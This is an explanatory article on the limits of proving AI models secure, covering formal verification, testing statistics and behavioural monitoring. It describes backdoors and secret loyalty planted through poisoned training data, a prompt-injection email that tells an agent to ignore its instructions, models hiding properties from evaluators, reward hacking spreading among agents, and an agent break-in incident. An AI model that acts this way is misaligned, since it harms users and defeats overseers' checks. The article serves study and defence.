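# Can AI Models Be Verified as Secure? Proof, Inspection and the Reliance on Behavioural Monitoring

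## What would it mean to verify that an AI model is secure?

Verifying that an AI model is secure means showing that a stated security property holds for every input or situation in a stated range. Engineers have done this for some small, carefully written programs, but nobody can yet do it for the large AI models that companies and governments use to write software, handle correspondence and operate other computer systems. Developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers instead test their models before release and monitor them in use.

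### Weights, activations and chains of thought

A large language model takes in text and produces text. A very long list of numbers, called weights, determines its answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as layers of simple processing units that loosely resemble brain cells, with each weight setting the strength of one connection.

The weights come from training. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and whenever the model gets an example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it would do slightly better. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A later stage rewards the model for answers that people prefer, or that a computer can check, and penalises the rest. Nobody picks individual weights or writes down the rules that the model ends up following. After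 training, the weights stay fixed until the developer updates them.

When a message arrives, the model converts it into numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are called activations. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every message, the activations are specific to one message. They are a complete record of what the model computed for it, but that record is in numbers.

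Many current models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. It is by far the easiest part to read, but it is output that the model writes, not a record of the activations. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, calls the reasoning trace a channel that the model controls. A chain of thought therefore counts as black-box evidence, the kind available to an observer who sees only inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use the weights or the activations, and interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from them.

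A model is only part of a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. An agent is a system in which the surrounding software lets the model act, for example by opening files, sending messages or running programs.

### Three meanings of "secure"

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read its email, look things up in its files and send replies. One of the files is a confidential personnel record, which the agent must never disclose to anyone outside the company. The agent could break this rule for three different reasons.

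A model may be insecure because somebody has tampered with it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. The term comes from information security, where integrity sits beside confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the system runs when people need it). Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The mildest subversion is a broad political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, an attacker might slip documents into an office agent's training data so that it emails out personnel records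 whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. Banerjee and Aarne rank secret loyalty as the worst subversion, because the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the abilities this would take, but might soon.

Part of integrity is easy to check. A checksum, a short code that a computer derives from a file, shows whether the weights in use are the ones the developer signed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums against an attacker who swaps one set of weights for another. Checksums don't help if an attacker poisoned the training data, because the developer then signs the poisoned weights.

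A model that no one has tampered with can still be manipulated by a hostile input. For example, an outsider could send the company an email that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and attach the personnel file. This attacker needs only the company's email address, not access to the training data or the weights. Robustness is the claim that no such input can turn the model against its user.

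The agent may also disclose the record without an attacker. For example, a client asks why a project is late, and the agent attaches the record because the employee's illness explains the delay. The model has taken an unauthorised action on its own, either by mistake or because training left it with an aim its developer did not intend. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as the things that effective monitoring can detect.

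One of these claims can be true while another is false, and they need different kinds of evidence. Integrity concerns the model's past, robustness concerns messages that nobody has sent yet, and the claim about unauthorised action concerns what the model tends to do when left alone. A proof that the agent cannot disclose the record, whatever arrives in its inbox, would rule out the leak from any of these causes. It would not show that nobody had tampered with the model, only that tampering could not cause the leak. Without such a proof, each claim needs separate evidence.

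### From "it did not" to "it cannot"

Someone who vouches for the office agent could mean any of four things.

| Statement | What it covers | Evidence it needs | What delivers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It did not disclose the record in this run" | One run | A full log, and a reliable way to recognise a disclosure | Monitoring |
| "It did not in our tests" | The runs that the testers chose | The test inputs and the results | Testing |
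| "It will rarely do so in use" | Future runs, with whatever users and attackers send | A measured rate, and grounds for expecting real use to resemble the measured runs | Testing and monitoring, in part |
| "It cannot" | Every input in a stated range | A proof, or an exhaustive check, against a specification | Verification |

Symbols make the differences between the rows easier to see. Let *x* be everything that affects one run: the emails, files, instructions, and random draws by which the model picks its words. Let *D(x)* be 1 if the agent discloses the record in that run and 0 otherwise. "It did not in this run" means *D(x)* = 0 for a single *x*. "It did not in our tests" means *D(x)* = 0 for every *x* in a finite list, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. "It will rarely do so in use" means that, for an *x* that comes from real use, the probability that *D(x)* = 1 is below some small number ε. "It cannot"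 means *D(x)* = 0 for every *x* in a stated set *X*.

*Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper about checking the code that AI agents write, distinguishes the available methods in much the same way. Tests check finitely many inputs, so a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input nobody tried. Runtime checks cover every execution in production, but they only detect errors, and they slow the program down. Proofs give a mathematical guarantee but require a much fuller specification, meaning a precise statement of what the program must or must not do.

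Even the most modest claim takes some work to establish. A monitor that searches outgoing mail for the employee's name will miss a message that describes the illness without naming the employee. If the monitor can block messages before they are sent, it also reduces the number of leaks, but the model is still just as prone to leak. Test results also go out of date when the model's weights change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that an evaluation describes the model as it was at the time of testing.

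An agent that only rarely discloses confidential information is secure enough for many purposes, but rare disclosures can still add up. If it handles 5,000 messages a day and discloses something confidential once in 10,000, it leaks every other day on average. The rate is also a poor guide to how the agent will hold up against an attacker, who keeps trying until a message works instead of sending messages at random. Defenders of statistical assurance cite aviation and medical devices, where regulators accept small measured risks. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. The most capable AI models do not yet have limits of that kind.

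Seth and Sankarapu also sort security claims by whether behavioural evidence can settle them. They argue that it can show that a capability is present, or put bounds on bias and robustness, but cannot show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides a property throughout the evaluation produces the same evaluation results as a model that never had it. They are probably too generous about robustness. A test can bound the failure rate over a stated collection of inputs, but an attacker looks for a single input outside that collection that makes the model fail. For the office agent, one successful email proves that an outsider can extract the record, but no number of unsuccessful emails proves that an outsider can't.

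### What "cannot" looks like in ordinary software

The best-known example of software with a proof of what it cannot do is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and decides which program may use which memory and which device. The project's proofs establish that the kernel's code, about 10,000 lines, does what its specification describes "and nothing more". Further proofs show that, in the configurations they cover, a program running on top of the kernel cannot alter another program's data without authorisation, block its access to resources, or learn its secrets. A computer has checked every step. Nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the main proof was finished in 2009. People have found defects in the parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, which suggests that the clean record is not just due to luck or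 light use.

Even so, this "cannot" depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists: the hardware works and nobody has tampered with it, about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code are correct (on Arm processors), and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The secrecy proof leaves out timing channels, where one program infers another's secrets from how long things take. The project states that there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world. It also still tests verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted. Verification therefore means that a stated property holds for every case the proof covers, provided that a short list of assumptions is true.

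The seL4 team could do this because they had a specification and source code to compare, both written by people with a definite meaning in mind. The specification and the code are both a problem for the office agent.

*Intent Formalization* observes that verification tools cannot be used until somebody supplies a specification. The instruction "Never disclose the record" is clear enough to a new employee, but a proof checker cannot check it because it does not define disclosure. For example, it leaves open whether the agent discloses the record by confirming that it exists, or by declining to answer in a way that gives the answer away. One can write an exact rule for a narrow case, such as that the employee's identity number never appears in an outgoing message, but that rule covers only a small part of what the company cares about.

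Anyone who holds a model's weights can print every number and repeat every multiplication, but they lack a way to get from the numbers to a meaning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating weight inspection as code review. There may be no clean copy of the model to compare with, and there is no mature, general method for working out what the model will do from a suspicious pattern in its weights. Size makes this worse. Seth and Sankarapu use 405 billion weights as a reference point for top-class models, which is around 40 million for each of the 10,000 lines of verified code in seL4. The main difficulty, though, is that training does not aim to produce readable weights, whereas programmers wrote seL4's code for other people to read.

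### The argument for watching behaviour

The case for relying on behaviour, as researchers and officials now tend to make it, runs roughly as follows.

1. Mathematical proofs of security do not reach large models.
2. Tests only sample what a model might do.
3. Reading a model's internals could, in principle, fill the gap that tests leave.
4. Nobody can yet read the internals well enough to fill it.
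5. So assurance, meaning the whole body of evidence and argument for trusting a system in a given use, falls back on watching behaviour.

Few writers set out all five steps, but the individual steps are easy to find in the literature. Seth and Sankarapu hold that behavioural tests cannot support claims that something is absent from a model, and that interpretability is not mature enough to replace them. Barez and colleagues explain why examining a model's internals should help. Two models can give identical answers but compute them in radically different ways, one soundly and the other by a shortcut that fails in new conditions, and their answers alone cannot distinguish them. Banerjee and Aarne describe AI control, an approach that focuses on catching and blocking bad actions as they happen, since certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible.

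The argument considers proof, testing and inspection of the model, but it overlooks the option of protecting the personnel record by preventing the agent from opening it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes formal verification for this sort of barrier, such as the access controls that determine which files a process can read. Such a barrier supports the claim "it cannot" for the system, even if nobody understands the model inside. But barriers also limit what the agent can do, and one that cannot open personnel records is no help to the personnel department. The need to fall back on monitoring therefore applies mainly to whatever the agent must access to do its job. The argument explains why people are left with monitoring, but it does not show that monitoring is good enough.

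The limit on testing is permanent, because no amount of testing could cover every possible input. A twenty-word email in a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁸⁰ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but Banerjee and Aarne note that a backdoor's trigger can be gibberish too. The limit on proof seems to depend more on current methods and the size of current models, so it could change.

Whether the internals will stay out of reach is in dispute. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) examines an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators worked mostly from the agents' transcripts, and as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations. "It looked unreadable because it went unread," Henry writes. This is a fair criticism of the investigation but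 weaker evidence about the tools for reading activations, since nobody learned whether they would have worked. Henry concedes that the tools for an episode this long and complicated are at an early stage.

Barez and colleagues suggest that any account of a model simple enough for a person to follow may have to leave something out, because models spread their representations over many components. Nobody can say how much it would omit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* adds a strict condition for using a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to rule out a hidden aim. Finding no sign of the aim proves its absence only if the probe loses nothing of the representation it reads, and then only for that representation. Together, these points can seem to imply that no human-readable explanation will ever certify a model.

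This conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Engineers who verify ordinary software often leave out detail, which does no harm as long as the missing detail cannot affect the property they are verifying. A proof does not need to be readable either, because a computer can check it. No person may well ever follow everything a large model computes, but that would not mean nobody can ever show that the office agent keeps one record confidential. Seth and Sankarapu are sceptical, but they write "not yet" and name results that would change their minds within two or three years. One is that evaluators begin to catch hidden objectives routinely, before release, from behaviour alone.

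## Can security be proved mathematically for a neural network?

Security can be proved mathematically for small networks if someone can write the security property as a statement about numbers. Researchers have proved such properties of networks that advise aircraft, classify images and control machinery. No one can yet do this for a large language model, partly because of its size and partly for reasons that a faster computer would not remove.

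### Bounding and splitting

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU units ("rectified linear units"). A ReLU unit passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into 0, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Take a network with a single input *x*, somewhere between −1 and 1, and two such units. Its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Suppose the specification is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A tester could try a million values of *x* and still leave infinitely many untried. A verifier, a program that searches for a proof, works with whole ranges instead. Since *x* and −*x* both lie between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) both lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives *y* ≤ 2. This method, called interval arithmetic, gives a bound that is true but too loose to prove the specification.

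The bound is loose because interval arithmetic tracks the range of each unit separately and ignores that both depend on the same *x*. It therefore allows both units to reach 1 at once, which is impossible because one needs *x* = 1 and the other needs *x* = −1.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers that fact. If *x* is 0 or more, the first unit gives *x* and the second gives 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is 0 or less, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so *y* is always at most 1.

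The difficulty is the number of cases. A unit is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative within the range. Each undecided unit has two cases, so *n* of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Often far fewer need checking. The toy network has four possible combinations, but the sign of *x* decides both units together, so two cases were enough. Good verifiers reduce the number of cases by tightening the bounds until most units are decided, splitting only where the bound is still too loose, and dropping a case as soon as its bound proves the specification. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), very loose bounds can cause such methods to make "stupid mistakes", but the methods work well in practice.

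### Advice for aircraft

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended verification from toy examples to networks designed for practical use. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues applied their method to the 45 networks in an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn.

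They proved, for example, that the system always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice.

The program searches for a violation of the property using an extension of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. At first it lets some units break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only when the repairs fail. If the program finds consistent values for all the units, it has found a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violation exists.

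Katz and colleagues also report that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it, but no known method quickly finds or rules out violations in every case, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. A problem set described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) helps to show why. Its designer turned random logic puzzles into small ReLU networks, so that a suitable input exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and these are among the standard hard problems of computer science. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't establish how hard any particular network is to verify.

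### How far verifiers have come

The VNN-COMP competition has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 problem sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 problem sets, with 3,373 problems in total, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding and splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems (94%): it proved the property in 1,982 and found counterexamples in 1,182.

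The 94% score depends on the problems, almost a third of which involve text classifiers with about 4,000 weights, so it doesn't show that the field has nearly finished its work.

| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right for given ranges of position and speed |
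| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A tiny change to the pixels does not change the label |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels do not change the label |
| Top-class language model | 405 billion | No agreed specification |

The last row uses Seth and Sankarapu's reference figure. It is about 3,000 times the size of VGGNet-16, the largest network anyone entered, though not necessarily the largest a tool could handle. It is also more than five million times the size of the vision transformers, a more important comparison because language models are transformers too. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed those two vision transformers, deliberately made them small, with two or three layers each, and replaced one standard component because transformers are so hard to verify. The two networks correctly label about 60% of images from a collection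 with ten kinds of object. Work on language models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper intended as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the 2026 problem sets uses image classifiers trained this way. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range, one network labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify the label for 66%. When the limit was 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5%. Even for these networks, about 5% of 60,000 checks exceeded the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

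The text classifiers most resemble the office agent, and they show how little a proof about text may cover. A language model first turns a sentence into 30 numbers. A small network then classifies it, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around them in the 30-dimensional space, and used verifiers to try to prove that every point in the box gets the right class. A successful proof covers the small network but not the language model, and a rewording that nobody generated could fall outside the box.

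Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong or unsupported answer, although the winner returned only one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers as it runs the network. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that another program can check, as already happens for seL4. For larger networks, two of the tools also offer statistical guarantees, which take less computation. For the office agent, such guarantees would support "it will rarely do so" rather than "it cannot".

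### Rice's theorem

People often argue that better verifiers can never be enough because verification is impossible in general. The argument usually rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

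To see why, suppose an algorithm could determine, for every program, whether that program would ever email out the personnel record. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then emails the record. The algorithm's output for the new program would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every P, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

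The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, and the seL4 project has produced several. The argument also depends on P being able to run forever, which a fixed neural network can't do because it performs a set number of operations on each input. If the input has a maximum length and the numbers have limited precision, there are only finitely many inputs, and someone could in principle run the network on all of them. Checking every input would therefore prove any true claim that the network never does something. But that proof would be far too long to carry out, because even a twenty-word email can take 10⁸⁰ forms.

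Agents complicate this because they can write programs, run them and keep notes. With unlimited time and memory, such systems could carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem would apply to them. Capping time and memory makes the problem finite again, but no easier in practice. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws on incomputability and unverifiability, among other limits, to argue that complete control of AI is unattainable. Complete control here means that people can fully predict what the AI does and that it always meets its safety requirements. Haider may be right about that standard, but keeping one record confidential is a much weaker requirement.

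### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Running a network on every possible input proves how it behaves on them, but this usually takes far too long. Someone who understands how the network works might find a shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this idea on 151 very small transformers, each meant to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to run them all and measure each model's exact accuracy.

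They then worked out what the models had learned. A transformer has an attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the model then copies whatever gets the most attention. Because of this structure, a shorter proof needs to check only simple sequences, formed from the inputs, that contain at most three different numbers. If the model gets all the sequences formed from an input right, it must also get that input right. Even shorter proofs group similar cases and assume the worst about each group.

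| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Group similar cases and assume the worst | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower, which is a very good trade-off. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by a further 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. For some of them, models that matched the explanation more closely had tighter bounds without needing longer proofs.

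The main difficulty is bounding how small errors combine. To shorten a proof, the researchers replaced parts of the model with simple approximations, each with a small error. They had no short account of how these errors combine, so the proof had to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one case this made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof established nothing useful. Interval arithmetic has the same problem in the toy network, where it lets both units reach 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in a real network. If they are right, a large model could behave well for reasons that no short proof can capture. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would mean giving up the guarantee that a failure cannot happen.

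An average is also a poor fit for security, because an attacker needs only one error. A bound of 95.3% allows for errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, while the models fail on about 13,000. The method can handle any property that has a formal specification, but proving that something never happens requires a bound of exactly 100%.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, gives compact proofs another use, grading explanations of a model. A good explanation should yield a short proof with a tight bound. The paper cites further work with the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Using the method on a frontier model would first require an explanation of the model, and how much of such a model researchers can explain is a separate question.

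### What the proof would have to be about

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would still need a specification. Specifications were unusually easy to write for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities such as speed and direction, which let an engineer replace "sufficiently far away" with a number.

"Does no harm" has no such translation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, a dose that is safe for one patient can be dangerous for another. The rule could instead be that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

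An easily measured substitute for security, such as a ban on writing an employee's name, may fail exactly when a capable system optimizes for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The third obstacle is that a proof about a network only relates its inputs to its outputs, whereas people usually care about what happens next. The ACAS Xu proofs show that the network gives suitable advice for certain sensor readings, but not that the readings are correct or that the aircraft turns in time. In the office, sending a file to a colleague is harmless unless that colleague's mail is automatically forwarded outside the company. Proving that the agent never causes a disclosure would require a formal description of the mail system and the people who use it. Narrow rules, such as never including an identity number in an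 outgoing message, are attractive because they need no such description.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which deals directly with the specification and the outside world. It adds three parts to the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

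"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways to build each part of its proposed system by how much safety they would provide. The options for the world model range from having none, through black-box simulators, to models formally derived from physics. The options for the verifier range from no guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read, and only the top three of the eleven verifier levels would count as strong.

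Any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and they give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps, an error probability of one in a million per step gives a guaranteed safety probability of 99.9%, while one in a thousand gives about 37%.

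The approach does not require proofs about the AI's weights, since the verifier can check what the AI proposes to do. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of formal methods, called model weights "completely intractable to reason about". Nora Ammann, a leading advocate of formal methods who co-wrote the proposal, largely agrees. Her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, says that the guarantees were never meant to be about large models. The two therefore disagree little about whether a frontier model can be proved secure from its weights.

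They disagree about the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics or biology. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proofs covered bugs in the code, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson also reasons that if it were practical to prove that a drone cannot crash, somebody would already be selling such proofs, because they would be worth a great deal of money.

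Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the threats people worry about most. Predicting what a new virus does to a person, Dickson argues, would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells over a period of years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Scientists would also need to start from detailed measurements of a body, which nobody has.

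Ammann answers that a world model has to be true but does not have to be exact. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells. If none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a cell, the virus is safe, and showing this does not require simulating a human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts.

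This is a good answer to the demand for a whole-body simulation. Like interval arithmetic, it relies on bounds that can be loose as long as they are true, and it has the same weakness, because a true bound can be too loose to be useful. One commenter on Ammann's reply, who attended the workshop that drafted the proposal, called the claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible "risible". The virus test also covers only one route to harm, since, as Dickson points out, somebody could insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA.

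Part of the dispute is about how much the proposal promises. Dickson thinks its supporters expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the proposal, because the specification can allow for some probability of harm. Another co-author of the proposal adds, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that the plan was for a biosafety board to approve a list of safe DNA sequences and for the machine to make only those, rather than to compute which sequences are harmful. This is much easier to specify, but the board would still have the hard task of deciding which sequences are safe.

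Dickson expects AI to help with proving theorems, but not with modelling and specification until it is too late. The 2026 competition supports the first prediction. The runner-up, a verifier called Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will soon speed up modelling as well, with human experts checking the results. There is less evidence for this so far, and being good at finding proofs does not show that a tool can specify what should be proved.

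A proof must also apply to the system in use, and a customer who reaches a chatbot over the internet cannot see which model is answering. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, but concedes that it too depends on hardware that nobody has tampered with.

Even the complete proposal includes monitoring. If observations differ from the world model's predictions, the system switches to a more cautious backup. The guarantee depends on assumptions, so people have a reason to check whether those assumptions hold. The same commenter therefore went too far in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

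The commenter's complaint about scope is harder to answer. Supporters tend to stress closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. Ammann sees good uses in electrical grids, supply chains and critical software, but does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. An agent that reads and answers a company's email has the same problem.

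## Why is passing tests not verification?

Passing tests is not verification because tests cover only the inputs that somebody ran. With enough tests, a developer can set an upper bound on how often a model fails, but doing this for the rarest and most serious failures can take more tests than anyone can run. The bound also holds only if real use resembles the tests and the model behaves the same way in both.

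### The rule of three

Suppose the developer of the office agent runs 10,000 test emails, and the agent never discloses the personnel record. Let *p* be the probability that it discloses the record when it handles one email. If the tests are independent, the probability that *n* of them all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean result would be surprising. By convention, a surprising result is one that had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the borderline case is

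(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. An agent that handles 5,000 messages a day could therefore disclose the record once or twice a day and still have had a reasonable chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

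| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is good enough for many jobs. If a company can accept one bad reply in 1,000, 3,000 clean tests are enough. But the tests have to be independent, and 10,000 rewordings of the same three emails are closer to three tests than to 10,000.

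### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

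Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated at NASA how long it would take to test whether life-critical software is reliable enough. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help much, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. For one program, they projected that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it met the target, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

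Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and it would have to run for a billion hours to have an even chance of lasting another billion. If we count uses instead of hours, a system that has passed 10,000 tests in a row has about one chance in 100,000 of getting through the next billion uses without failing.

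Confidence can also come from sources other than testing, such as a simple design or a small change to a design that people already trust. But an engineer who tests a system for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million without failing must rely almost entirely on what they believed before the test. There is little basis for such a belief about a large language model, because its design is not simple and nobody has a theory that predicts when it will fail.

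In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. But they rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because how much testing can show depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to the software that runs the tests and the method of judging the results.

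A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so three billion short tests may be feasible. For agents, three billion tests at ten cents each would cost $300 million, and the developer would need to run a new set for each new version of the weights. People could not grade that many results, so another model would have to, and it would make mistakes. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to count how often models cheat in its evaluations, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a grader cannot recognise one kind of disclosure, three billion clean results are no evidence that the model avoids it.

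### Inputs unlike the tests

Even with a perfect grader, the 3/*n* bound applies only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Someone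 who tested the agents one at a time could correctly measure a low rate of cheating, but that result would be useless to a company that runs them in teams.

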